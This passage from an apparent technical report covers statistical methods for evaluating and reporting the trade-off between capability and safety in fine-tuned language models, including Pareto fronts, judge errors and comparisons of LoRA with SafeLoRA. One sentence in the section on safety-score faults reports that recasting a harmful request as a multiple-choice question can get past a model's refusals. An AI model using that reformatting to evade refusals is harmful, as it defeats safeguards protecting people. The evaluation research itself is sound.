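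Asking for several answers to each prompt also helps, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points for an ordinary comparison to detect the difference. Pairing the questions lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain may be different for safety prompts. Miller warns against getting steadier scores by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour, so the team would no longer be testing the model it plans to use.

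The formula above also assumes the prompts are independent. If the 500 prompts are 100 requests in five wordings each, and the model always treats the five wordings alike, D's standard error is 2.7 points. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library with ready-made tests for paired and grouped questions.

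### Points that reached the front by luck

The scores on an achieved front are more often too high than too low. Any one checkpoint's score is about equally likely to be either, but a checkpoint is more likely to reach the front if its score is too high. Suppose five training runs each produce a model that answers 92% of harmful prompts safely, and the team tests each one on a separate set of 500 prompts. The highest of the five scores will be about 93.4% on average. *KNN-Averaging for Noisy Multi-objective Optimisation* (2021) demonstrates the effect on a standard test problem with added noise. The undominated points appeared to lie well beyond the true front, and repeated evaluation showed that their true values were worse.

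The usual remedy is to choose checkpoints by their scores on a validation set and report their scores on a separate test set. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) points out a difficulty with doing this for fronts, which is that a checkpoint can be undominated on the validation set but dominated on the test set. If the team then drops it, the reported front looks better than what users will get, because someone choosing from the validation scores could have picked the dropped checkpoint.

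Feurer and colleagues therefore calculate two fronts. The optimistic front contains the checkpoints that are still undominated on the test set. The pessimistic front contains those that don't dominate any of the others, as if users always picked the worse option when there is one. Suppose we run a fresh test on A to G, and only C's safety score changes, falling from 93 to 91. D now dominates C, so the optimistic front leaves out C, while the pessimistic front keeps C and leaves out D.

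The difference between the two fronts shows how far users could be misled. Feurer and colleagues measure it with the hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area a front dominates, bounded by a fixed bad point. With the nadir point (52, 66) as the bound, the area is 618 for the optimistic front and 582 for the pessimistic one, so the "approximation gap" is 36, or about 6% of the optimistic area. The gap would be zero if every checkpoint on the original front were still undominated.

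Feurer and colleagues tested two simple kinds of classifier on a credit dataset of 1,000 records, keeping 200 for the final test. For the random forest, they increased the search from 200 settings to 500. The hypervolume on the validation set rose from 0.643 to 0.656, but the pessimistic hypervolume on the test set, which reflects the outcome for an unlucky user, fell from 0.606 to 0.572. The gap between the optimistic and pessimistic hypervolumes reached about 10% of the optimistic one. They chose this dataset because results on it vary a lot, so the experiment shows that the problem exists but not how large it is for language models.

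In *MO-CAPO*, Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make a language model accurate and cheap to run. They chose prompts on 300 questions and tested them on 500 others, using three models and four tasks. The gaps between the two sets of results were mostly small, with exceptions on a news-classification task and a programming task. They warn about a common type of plot that combines the fronts from several runs into a band. A narrow band suggests reliable results, but the plot can hide bad choices because it includes only points that are undominated on the test set.

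Branke's solution is to simulate the choice. For each of many possible preferences, his method picks the option with the best measured scores and then records how good that option really is. In his example, adding noise improved a standard measure of front quality from 12.7 to 7.1, where lower is better, because lucky scores made the front look better. Branke's own measure got worse, from 13.0 to 13.4. He adds that leaving out an undominated option can help if its scores are very uncertain.

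### A confidence band around the front

In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) study classifiers that trade accuracy against fairness, such as equal selection rates for different groups. They evaluated one model on two samples of test data and got a different trade-off curve from each. At accuracies between 62% and 66%, one curve looked clearly worse. If the curves had come from two training methods, a reader would have attributed this difference to the methods.

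To avoid such mistakes, they draw a band that should contain the best attainable trade-off. At each setting they calculate a low estimate of accuracy and a high estimate of unfairness, each with at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong. They can then be 95% confident that some attainable model is at least that accurate and at least that fair. The same calculation for D, with 500 harmful prompts and 1,000 task questions, gives low estimates of 68.2% accuracy and 89.6% safe answers. This edge of the band is valid even if the team trained D badly, because better training could only raise the front.

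The 95% applies to one point at a time. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) uses a standard argument, the union bound, to turn separate guarantees for each objective into a joint one. The same argument works for several checkpoints. Nine checkpoints with two scores each make 18 estimates. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the team needs about 99.7% confidence in each, which widens D's margin of error on safety from 2.4 points to 3.6.

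### Faults in the safety score

More prompts don't help if the team marks the replies wrongly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues began their study because earlier papers on safe fine-tuning had used different settings, harmful prompts and judges, which made their results hard to compare. They fine-tuned two Llama models and two Qwen models, with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The five datasets covered school maths (GSM8K), science problems with reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science (ARC), true-or-false reading questions (BoolQ) and general instructions (Alpaca).

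For each model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings, combining two adapter sizes with two choices of which layers to change, and made five passes through the data. This gave 400 LoRA checkpoints. They tested safety with 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. Llama Guard 3, a model trained by Meta, classified the replies as safe or unsafe.

After training on ARC or BoolQ, which teach very short answers, some models answered harmful prompts with a single letter or word. One prompt described a murder and asked for a guide to destroying the evidence, and the model replied "FALSE". The judge, Llama Guard, classified many such replies as unsafe, although they help nobody commit a crime. It put the rate of harmful replies at 48.74% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on ARC. These errors make fine-tuning look more dangerous than it is and overstate the benefit of any safety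 method that happens to keep the model coherent.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity, which is high when text is hard for a language model to predict, alongside every safety score. They also suggest rewriting the harmful prompts in the task's format. This could reveal dangers that ordinary prompts miss, since other researchers have found that turning a harmful request into a multiple-choice question can get past a model's refusals.

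A second judge, released with the SORRY-Bench prompt collection, measured whether the model complied with the request. For models trained on Alpaca, compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, because some replies answered the request without being harmful. The two measures agreed less for smaller models. As training went on, the smallest Llama model's replies were rated less harmful but more compliant. A team could therefore report that safety had improved or worsened, depending on which judge it used.

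The measured change in safety also depended on the choice of prompts. After training on school maths, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful replies much less often than before on SORRY-Bench, but more often on prompts selected for clearly harmful intent. Other aspects of safety can change without affecting either score. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) found that steering a model towards one safety goal often shifted its behaviour on others.

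A judge distorts the front even when its error rates are the same for every checkpoint. Suppose the nine checkpoints' scores are the true ones, and a judge catches 90% of unsafe replies but wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. It would give A 95.3% instead of 98%, and G 67.4% instead of 66%. The order stays the same, but the range of safety scores shrinks from 32 points to 28, so the trade-off looks milder. If the error rates differ between checkpoints, as they do when only some give incoherent replies, the order can also change. A team can correct for the judge's errors by having people mark a sample of replies from every checkpoint. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a method by Feng and colleagues for doing this to certify that a failure rate is below a limit.

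### LoRA and SafeLoRA compared

SafeLoRA estimates which changes to a model's weights matter for safety by comparing a chat model with its version from before safety training. It then adjusts the parts of a LoRA update that fit poorly with those changes. It needs no extra training or data. In each case, Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose the most accurate LoRA checkpoint and the most accurate and safest SafeLoRA checkpoints. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the rate of harmful replies, both in percent. The last column compares LoRA with the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint.

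| Task | Model | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest | Which dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 1B | 35.78 / 11.23 | 32.68 / 7.23 | 31.08 / 5.74 | Neither |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 68.46 / 6.93 | 67.78 / 3.18 | 49.73 / 2.50 | Neither |
| GSM8K | Qwen 4B | 72.78 / 8.46 | 79.08 / 6.94 | 78.09 / 6.59 | SafeLoRA |
| GSM8K | Qwen 8B | 76.80 / 7.03 | 81.58 / 5.86 | 70.96 / 5.11 | SafeLoRA |
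| Science10k | Llama 1B | 55.40 / 10.76 | 47.40 / 8.27 | 46.33 / 5.98 | Neither |
| Science10k | Llama 8B | 74.07 / 3.62 | 69.93 / 6.72 | 67.73 / 3.29 | LoRA |
| Science10k | Qwen 4B | 75.27 / 14.15 | 76.80 / 8.31 | 76.80 / 8.31 | SafeLoRA |
| Science10k | Qwen 8B | 77.73 / 5.71 | 75.93 / 9.74 | 67.80 / 6.57 | LoRA |
| ARC | Llama 1B | 68.64 / 10.65 | 67.61 / 4.77 | 63.50 / 3.06 | Neither |
| ARC | Llama 8B | 85.60 / 6.51 | 85.60 / 5.17 | 82.78 / 1.75 | SafeLoRA |
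| ARC | Qwen 4B | 86.89 / 48.74 | 85.86 / 5.75 | 84.83 / 4.48 | Neither |
| ARC | Qwen 8B | 91.00 / 35.76 | 91.77 / 18.62 | 91.52 / 18.33 | SafeLoRA |
| BoolQ | Llama 1B | 87.31 / 17.14 | 86.56 / 17.12 | 85.25 / 12.76 | Neither |
| BoolQ | Llama 8B | 90.81 / 7.78 | 90.69 / 10.02 | 90.44 / 7.11 | LoRA |
| BoolQ | Qwen 4B | 90.06 / 5.18 | 89.94 / 5.21 | 88.00 / 4.52 | LoRA |
| BoolQ | Qwen 8B | 91.31 / 7.10 | 90.94 / 8.16 | 90.31 / 6.49 | LoRA |

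SafeLoRA dominates in five cases, LoRA dominates in five, and there is a trade-off in the other six. The paper says that SafeLoRA made the Llama models safer but less capable. This describes the 1-billion-parameter model well, but on Science10k, the larger model's most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint was less accurate than LoRA and gave nearly twice as many harmful replies.

Some of these results could easily be due to chance. On GSM8K, a test of school maths, LoRA stays on the front with the larger Llama model because it answers nine more questions correctly out of 1,319. On BoolQ with the smaller Qwen model, LoRA dominates by two questions out of 1,600 and 0.03 points of harmfulness. The researchers also appear to have chosen the checkpoints and reported their scores on the same data. If 20 checkpoints had the same true accuracy on GSM8K and independent errors, the best would score about 2.4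 points above its true accuracy. The real effect is probably smaller because the checkpoints answered the same questions, and it should inflate both methods' scores about equally.

#### Why choosing the most accurate checkpoint is a preference

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that safety comparisons should start from a capability goal, which in practice means choosing settings by validation accuracy. Otherwise, a method can look safe just because it barely trained the model.

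But the rule also sets a preference before anyone has seen the trade-off. It always selects the most accurate model, however much worse that model is on the other measure, so in the invented set it selects G. The resulting comparison is useful to a customer who would always make that choice, but it may mislead one who would prefer F.

The comparison includes only the safest and the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoints. With the larger Llama model on school maths, they are 18 points apart on accuracy and 0.68 points apart on harmful replies. A customer might prefer a checkpoint between these two. The researchers had tried 20 combinations of settings and training length for each model and task, so they could have reported every undominated checkpoint without further training. Readers could then have compared the two methods at any accuracy they chose. Setting a minimum accuracy, such as 60% on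 this task, would also have excluded the barely trained models.

### Settings that nobody tried

Even a perfectly measured conflict may come from the training method, as may have happened with Plaut's models. This error always goes in one direction, because missing checkpoints can only make the achieved front worse.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models generally became less safe during the first and second passes through the data and then safer again, while accuracy kept rising in nearly all cases. A team that stopped after two passes would conclude that raising accuracy reduces safety, but if it had continued, it would have seen both improve. The researchers don't know why safety recovers. They also kept the learning rate and several other settings fixed, so better checkpoints may exist for both LoRA and SafeLoRA.

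Taufiq and colleagues face the same problem with the other edge of their band, which marks the best trade-off any model could plausibly achieve. Test data alone can't locate this edge, because it depends on the unknown gap between the models they trained and the best possible ones. They estimate the gap by training two more models separately. If either beats the original curve, they move the edge outwards by the largest improvement. They had to do this for two of their 12 curves.

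Suppose the team with the nine checkpoints does an extra run with a different learning rate, and it reaches 71% accuracy and 96% safe answers. That matches D on accuracy and is four points higher on safety, so the team should allow for the whole front being four points too low on safety. If the extra runs find nothing better, the trade-off is more likely to be real, but two runs can't prove that no better settings exist.

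### Checks before drawing a front or a region

- Test one checkpoint twice. If its two scores differ by as much as neighbouring checkpoints do, collect more answers.
- Give every checkpoint the same prompts, compare them prompt by prompt, and treat reworded versions of a request as one group. Mark any pair, such as C and D, whose order remains uncertain.
- Choose checkpoints on one set of prompts and report their scores on another. State how many checkpoints became dominated.
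- If the decision maker has set a floor, require the lower end of the confidence interval to clear it.
- Read some replies from every checkpoint, look for incoherent ones, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions.
- Repeat the comparison with a second judge and another collection of harmful prompts, and see whether the same checkpoints stay on the front.
- Train at least two more models, changing something that the sweep held fixed, before describing the trade-off as a limit.

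## Choosing how many points to show, and which

Without a stated preference to work from, a reporter who doesn't want to send all seven undominated checkpoints can send a few from across the front. For the hospital, these might be B (60% accuracy, 97% safe answers), D (71% and 92%) and F (76% and 78%).

Shortening a list of seven checkpoints saves little effort. But a team that mixes the weights of two trained models can easily measure hundreds of mixes, and optimisation software can return many more. Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang (2020), in *Solution Subset Selection for Final Decision Making in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization*, mention an earlier search that found 220,298 undominated solutions to a packing problem with four objectives. Nobody will read a list that long, so the team needs a rule for shortening it.

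### Knee points

A knee is a bend in the front where moving in either direction gains little on one objective and loses a lot on the other. D is the clearest example in the invented set. Moving from D to C gains one point of safety but loses five of accuracy, and moving to E gains three points of accuracy but loses six of safety. A simple test is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the front, A and G, and pick the point farthest beyond it. This also gives D, and changing the units of either score doesn't affect the result.

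Many people with moderate views would be happy with a knee, and D scores best under the widest range of weights. But a knee depends on the shape of the front, and a straight front has none. It also depends on which checkpoints the team trained. If the team had never trained D, E would be the knee by the same test, and E is six points less safe.

### Covering the most area

A team can also choose several points at once, by picking the set with the largest hypervolume. To calculate this area from the bad point (50, 60), the team sorts the checkpoints by accuracy and adds up one rectangle for each. For B, D and F, this gives

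(60 − 50)(97 − 60) + (71 − 60)(92 − 60) + (76 − 71)(78 − 60) = 370 + 352 + 90 = 812

All seven checkpoints cover 850, so the menu keeps 95.5% of the area. Of the 35 ways to choose three checkpoints from seven, this one covers the most. Repeating the calculation for other menu sizes shows how quickly the gains from adding checkpoints shrink.

| Menu size | Best menu | Area | Share of the full area |
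|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 672 | 79.1% |
| 2 | D, F | 762 | 89.6% |
| 3 | B, D, F | 812 | 95.5% |
| 4 | B, D, E, F | 836 | 98.4% |
| 5 | B, D, E, F and either C or G | 842 | 99.1% |
| 6 | B to G | 848 | 99.8% |
| 7 | A to G | 850 | 100% |

A team might reasonably stop at three or four checkpoints. However, the safest checkpoint, A, is added last. It adds only a strip two points wide and one point high, because it is barely more accurate than the bad point and barely safer than B. A menu of six covers 99.8% of the area but would be useless to someone who needs 98% safe answers.

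The result also depends on the bad point. Measured from (0, 0), the best menu of three is A, D and G. Ishibuchi and colleagues found the same effect when they chose nine points from 500 on a three-objective front. With the nadir point as the bad point, all nine were around the centre. As they moved the bad point further away, more of the nine were near the edges. They object that nobody can give the decision maker a convincing reason to use one bad point over another, or to care about hypervolume.

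### Minimising the average loss

Ishibuchi and colleagues propose a rule that is easier to explain. They imagine a decision maker who would have chosen checkpoint s from the full front but has to settle for checkpoint a from the menu. When higher scores are better, the loss is

loss(a, s) = √(sum over all objectives i of max(0, zᵢ(s) − zᵢ(a))²)

The formula counts only the objectives on which a is worse. Someone who wanted E and gets D loses three points of accuracy, and D's extra safety does not reduce that loss. The researchers assume that people take the option on the menu with the smallest loss, and that each point on the full front is equally likely to be someone's favourite. The best menu is then the one with the lowest average loss. They show that this average equals IGD⁺, an existing measure for comparing search algorithms.

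With a menu of B, D and F, someone who wanted A, C or G loses 1 point, someone who wanted E loses 3, and someone who wanted B, D or F loses nothing. The average loss is 6/7, or about 0.86 points, and no other menu of three has a lower average. A reporter could tell the hospital, "If you are equally likely to want any of the seven, you lose less than a point on average by choosing from this menu."

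The explanation depends on its assumptions being right. If the team had trained a second checkpoint with the same scores as E, the best menu would change to B, D and E, even though the hospital still wanted the same things. Ishibuchi and colleagues recognise that crowded parts of the front get too much weight. They suggest giving isolated points more weight, or thinning the set evenly before applying the rule.

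The formula also treats a point of accuracy and a point of safety as equal in value. Recording accuracy as a fraction would change the best menu from B, D and F to A, C and E. Readers also may not settle for the option the formula assigns them. A reader whose weights lead to E values a point of accuracy at between two and four points of safety, and would prefer F to D if that value is above 2.8.

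In the paper's experiments, minimising the average loss strongly favoured knees. On a wavy front with three knees, all nine selected points were in the knee regions, whereas maximising hypervolume also selected the two ends. Ishibuchi and colleagues suggest showing the best point on each objective alongside the menu, so the decision maker can see the range. They don't expect anyone to choose these extremes, which usually do very badly on some objective. For the hospital, this would add A and G, and a hospital with a very strict safety requirement might well choose A.

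Checking every possible menu to find the best one is easy with seven checkpoints but impractical with large sets, because there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose nine points from 500. Ishibuchi and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which usually finds a good menu but isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

### Limiting the worst regret

An average can hide a large loss for a few people. Nanongkai, Das Sarma and colleagues (2010), in *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases*, instead try to protect the unluckiest user. They have in mind a customer choosing a car by fuel economy and power, who can't say how much weight to put on each. For any given weights, the regret ratio of a menu is

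(best weighted score on the full front − best weighted score on the menu) / best weighted score on the full front

The maximum regret ratio is the highest value this ratio takes under any weights. For B, D and F, it is 1.3%, the loss to someone who cares only about accuracy and has to take F (76%) instead of G (77%). Someone who cares only about safety loses 1.0% by taking B instead of A. No other menu of three has a lower maximum, so B, D and F do best on area, average loss and regret.

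Nanongkai and colleagues prove that a small menu can always limit regret, however many options the full set contains. With k options on the menu and m objectives, the maximum regret ratio of the best menu is at most

(m − 1) / (t + m − 1), where t is (k − m + 1)^(1/(m − 1)) rounded down

For two objectives, this is simply 1/k. The proof uses a method called Cube, which puts the most accurate checkpoint on the menu, divides the accuracy scale from zero to the highest score, c, into k − 1 equal bands, and adds the safest checkpoint in each band. Whichever checkpoint a user wants, the menu then includes one from the same band that is at least as safe and at most c/(k − 1) less accurate. If the user's weight on accuracy is w, the loss is at most wc/(k − 1). The user could also take the most accurate checkpoint, which is worth at least wc. Dividing the largest possible loss by the smallest possible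 total gives

(1/(k − 1)) / (1 + 1/(k − 1)) = 1/k

The guarantee is weak for short menus. With three options and two objectives, it limits regret only to 33%, while the actual figure for B, D and F is 1.3%. The limit is 40% for eleven options and three objectives, and 67% for twenty options and five objectives. Cube does poorly on the invented set. All seven checkpoints fall in the upper of its two bands, so it selects only A and G, and someone who wanted D could lose 10%. Real results are usually much better than the bound. In Nanongkai and colleagues' experiments, ten options kept regret to 1% or less with two objectives, and twenty kept it to 16% or less with six. Finding the best menu is hard, though. *Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets* proves that a generalised version of the problem is NP-complete with three or more objectives, so no known method solves every large case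 quickly.

Recording accuracy as a fraction instead of a percentage doesn't change regret ratios, because the user's weights can compensate for the new scale. But the ratios do depend on where zero is on the scale. Replacing A with B lowers safe answers from 98% to 97%, a loss of 1.0%, but raises unsafe answers from 2% to 3%, a 50% increase. A hospital that counts unsafe answers would not consider this a small loss. Even a menu containing only D has a maximum regret ratio of just 7.8%, mostly because all the scores are far above zero.

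### Who the menu fails

The guarantee of at most 1.3% regret holds for readers who choose a checkpoint by weighting the objectives. A reader with a safety floor may do much worse. The table shows the most accurate checkpoint available at different whole-number safety floors.

| Safety floor (%) | From all seven | From B, D and F | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 or lower | G | F | 1 point |
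| 67 to 78 | F | F | None |
| 79 to 86 | E | D | 3 points |
| 87 to 92 | D | D | None |
| 93 | C | B | 6 points |
| 94 to 97 | B | B | None |
| 98 | A | Nothing | No model |

A hospital with a floor of 93 loses six points of accuracy without knowing it, because the menu omits C. A hospital with a floor of 98 would conclude that the team had no suitable model.

Nanongkai and colleagues' method can't fix the first problem, however many options it shows. They call an option a "junk point" if it is not the single best under any weights. They present it as an advantage that junk points don't affect the result, because a car dealer can't manipulate the menu by adding cars that nobody wants. C is unsupported, so it is a junk point, but it is the option that a hospital with a floor of 93 needs.

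For readers with floors, the best menu of three is A, B and D. Everyone who could find a model that met their floor on the full front still finds one, and none of them loses more than six points of accuracy. But this menu serves readers with weights less well. A reader who cares only about accuracy now gets D instead of G, a loss of 7.8% compared with 1.3% before. So a menu is safe only for the kinds of preference it was built for, and a reporter who knows that some readers will have legal minimums shouldn't rely on a rule designed for weights. Asking each reader whether they have a floor would avoid much of the loss.

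### Do people choose worse from many options?

The main reason for a menu is that too many options might overwhelm the reader, which psychologists call choice overload. In the best-known experiment, shoppers at an upmarket grocery store passed a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. About 30% of those who stopped at the 6-jam table later bought a jam, compared with 3% at the 24-jam table.

*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. It measured each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the groups in standard deviations, with positive values meaning that more options made things worse. The average was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12). A repeat of the jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket also found practically no effect. But the 63 results varied more than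 chance would explain, which suggests that choice overload occurs in some situations and not in others.

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and identified four conditions that make overload more likely: a complex set of options, a difficult task, uncertainty about one's own preferences, and a wish to spend little effort. After accounting for these conditions, they found a significant overall effect of the number of options.

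The two analyses may be more compatible than they look. In *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, Zhang and Xu (2021) argue that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls, and that the peak moves with the situation. If the curve is symmetrical and peaks at ten options, an experiment comparing six with 30 will show overload. If it peaks at 25, the same experiment will show that more is better. Averaging the two results could give roughly zero, although both effects are real. Zhang and Xu say that familiarity with the options moves the peak towards more options, while time pressure probably moves it towards fewer.

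Newer experiments still conflict on whether offering more options helps. In *Let Me Think About It*, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025) gave more than 2,248 people real money that they could donate to UK charities. Offering more charities improved both donations and the donors' experience. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. By contrast, UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* reports a large field experiment in which showing two items worked best for turning interested shoppers into buyers.

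#### From shoppers to expert decision makers

None of this shows that seven checkpoints are too many. In Scheibehenne and colleagues' analysis, the small sets averaged seven options and the large ones averaged 34.

Expertise should also help. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that d was 0.50 lower for people with expertise or clear prior preferences, who tended to benefit from a larger choice. But only five of the 63 results involved such people, and they were choosing chocolates, coffee, holidays and other consumer products. Most counted as having prior preferences because they already had an ideal product in mind. A hospital's safety officer may know a lot about medicine but not how many points of accuracy a point of safety is worth, and on that question may be more like a shopper choosing among 24 unfamiliar jams.

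Other features of the task make overload more likely. Scheibehenne and colleagues note that overload probably requires a large share of undominated options, because otherwise the choice is easy. On a Pareto front, every option is undominated. They also describe an experiment in which a larger set of options caused problems when people knew they would have to justify their decision. People who approve a model usually have to do the same. In one experiment with chocolates, time pressure had a very large effect (d = 1.21), but there were only 21 participants.

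The number of objectives may matter more than the number of checkpoints. In two experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues discuss, a larger choice reduced satisfaction when pencils were described by six attributes (d = 0.81) but not one, and when music players were described by nine (d = 0.54) but not four. If a report covers cost, speed, bias and several kinds of safety, grouping some of the objectives may help more than cutting the list from seven checkpoints to three.

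Most of these experiments measured whether people bought something or felt satisfied. Hospital staff may feel less satisfied after seeing seven checkpoints and still make a better decision, and the right decision may be to use none of them.

### Displays for two, three and more objectives

With two objectives, a scatter plot can show both the menu and the full front. The team can print B, D and F in a strong colour and the other checkpoints in grey, so a hospital with a floor of 93 can still see C. A staircase line through the points is more accurate than a smooth curve, because it bounds exactly the area that the real checkpoints dominate.

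A third objective is harder to draw. On a printed three-dimensional plot, it is hard to tell whether a point is high up or further back. Using two or three flat plots side by side, or colour for the third objective, avoids this, but either can make a good option look as if it doesn't belong on the front. For example, if H were on the front because of its low running cost, it would lie below and to the left of D on the plot of accuracy against safety, so the plot would need a label explaining why H is there.

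For four or more objectives, a parallel-coordinates plot gives each objective a vertical axis and draws each checkpoint as a line across all the axes. If two lines cross between neighbouring axes, each checkpoint is better on one of those two objectives. In the invented set, the lines for A to G all cross one another between accuracy and safety, while H's line stays below D's. Readers can easily compare only neighbouring axes, so the order of the axes affects which conflicts they notice.

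Spider charts, which arrange the axes like the spokes of a wheel, are worse because the order of the axes changes the area of a model's shape. If a model scores 100% on two of four objectives and zero on the others, its shape fills a quarter of the chart when the two strong objectives are next to each other, but has no area when they are opposite. A plain table is often better for comparing three or four checkpoints.

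Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, survey methods that help people after the search has finished, and note that this work is scattered across different fields. Besides visualisation, they cover exploring uncertainty and mining the set of solutions for patterns. For fine-tuned models, such a pattern might be that every checkpoint above 90% safety used the same training data. The hospital could learn more from this than from a picture of the front, because it would suggest what to ask the team to train next. Osika and colleagues describe interactivity, explainability and ethics as emerging research directions.

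### What averages hide

Every display so far depends on which scores the team averaged before drawing it. Suppose half of the harmful prompts concern medicines and half concern weapons. C might answer 93% of prompts safely on both subjects, while D answers 99% safely on medicines and 85% on weapons. Their averages would be the same 93% and 92% as before, but D dominates C on medicines, and C is eight points safer on weapons. A hospital worried about medicines and a customer worried about weapons need different fronts, because the averaged front is wrong for both.

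*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026), for example, presents a method that searches for harnesses that are accurate, safe and use few tokens. A harness is the code around a language model that writes its prompts, directs its calls and reads its output, and tokens are the units of text that determine much of the cost. The paper compares its method with ten others on 17 domains and 12 models. Its main plot of the three objectives shows each method as a single point, averaged over all domains and models, but the paper also plots a separate front for each domain.

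The domain results show why both are necessary. On a combined score for seven public benchmarks, MoMHa averages 0.461 and the next best method, DSPy, averages 0.377. About half of that lead comes from one programming benchmark, MBPP, where MoMHa scores 0.588 and DSPy 0.299. On the legal benchmark, MoMHa comes fourth. Results vary even more between models. MoMHa has the best average over the 12 models and ranks first on eight of them, but it comes ninth out of eleven on OpenAI's o4-mini, so a team using that model would choose badly if it relied on the average.

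The combined score hides more than the domains do. For method v on domain d, Mukherjee and Tanjim give it as

J = (accuracy of v on d) × (average safety of v) / ln(tokens used by v on d)

Since the safety term is the same in every domain, a method's score for programming depends partly on how it handles requests for illegal help. The researchers acknowledge this and also report the separate figures. The formula as written also can't produce the published scores. MoMHa averages 672 tokens per example, so even perfect accuracy and safety would give it only 0.15. The published figures must therefore include a rescaling that the formula leaves out.

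Averaging across domains can also remove a useful option from a menu. An earlier method, MH, adds no hypervolume once the comparison includes safety and tokens, so a menu chosen by hypervolume would leave it out. Yet on multiple-choice questions, MH's combined score is 0.407 and MoMHa's is 0.408, a difference well within the margin of error. If one option dominates another in every domain, it also dominates on average, but the reverse isn't always true. A team should check the individual domains before dropping an option that looks dominated on average, and build separate menus for customers who care about different domains.

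## Reporting capability and safety to readers with different needs

A hospital that commissions a model can tell the team what it wants, but readers of a published paper or leaderboard usually can't, because the team doesn't know who they are. One reader might run a homework service for children and need 97% of answers to be safe, while another runs a maths tool for 20 employees and would accept 80%. Other researchers may only want to know whether one training method beats another. No single preferred region suits all these readers, and whoever chooses the region can influence which method appears to win.

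### How a region can pick the winner

Suppose a rival team fine-tunes the same model with its own method and gets three checkpoints: P, with 64% accuracy and 96% safe answers; Q, with 70% and 90%; and R, with 79% and 70%. The table shows each team's most accurate checkpoint at different whole-number safety floors.

| Safety floor (%) | Best of the nine | Best of the rival's three | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
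| 66 or lower | G, 77 | R, 79 | Rival, by 2 points |
| 67 to 70 | F, 76 | R, 79 | Rival, by 3 |
| 71 to 78 | F, 76 | Q, 70 | The nine, by 6 |
| 79 to 86 | E, 74 | Q, 70 | The nine, by 4 |
| 87 to 90 | D, 71 | Q, 70 | The nine, by 1 |
| 91 to 92 | D, 71 | P, 64 | The nine, by 7 |
| 93 | C, 66 | P, 64 | The nine, by 2 |
| 94 to 96 | B, 60 | P, 64 | Rival, by 4 |
| 97 | B, 60 | Nothing | The nine |
| 98 | A, 52 | Nothing | The nine |

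The rival team can truthfully write that its method is four points more accurate at a floor of 95, or three points more accurate at a floor of 70. The original team can truthfully reply that its own method leads by one point at a floor of 90. A reader who sees just one of these comparisons can't know that the rival method leads at only eight of the 33 whole-number floors from 66 to 98.

Weighting accuracy and safety leaves the same freedom. P ranks first if a point of accuracy is worth between 0.25 and 0.57 points of safety, and R ranks first if it is worth more than 3.2. At any other ratio, one of the nine ranks first, and with equal weights it is D.

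Combining the two sets of results shows that D dominates Q and R dominates G. The combined front consists of A, B, C, D, E, F, P and R, so neither method is better overall.

Reporting the best of several comparisons also makes a false lead more likely. Suppose the two methods are equally good, and each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant lead for the rival. A team that makes ten independent comparisons will find at least one such lead 22% of the time, since 1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 0.22. Neighbouring floors often yield the same checkpoints, so the comparisons aren't independent and the real figure would be lower, but still well above 2.5%.

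### Fixing the region in advance

A team can avoid adjusting its preferred region to suit the results by recording the region before it sees any test scores. The record should include a full statement of the region, the test prompts, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint within the region. For example, a team that has recorded "most accurate checkpoint with at least 90% safe answers" can't quietly switch to 95% after seeing the scores.

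The record should define the region by scores, because the same training setting can have different effects on different tasks. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths, database code, summaries and the detection of toxic text. For each task they varied α, a weight that balances the safety loss against the task loss. The model could improve at code over a fairly wide range of α without losing much safety, but the range for maths was narrow.

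They then marked an "optimal α interval" for each task, where the utility gains are significant and the loss of safety is controlled. Some of these intervals barely overlapped, which is good evidence against using one value of α everywhere. But they chose the intervals after seeing the results and defined them without numbers, so another team could mark different intervals on the same curves. Any reader could have checked a rule such as "at most two points less safe than the original model, with at least half of the possible gain in accuracy".

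The effect of α is also unclear. The printed formula multiplies the safety loss by α and the task loss by 1 − α, so a higher α should favour safety. According to the text, however, utility rises and safety falls as α increases. A practitioner who copied a value of 0.8 might therefore get the opposite balance from the one intended.

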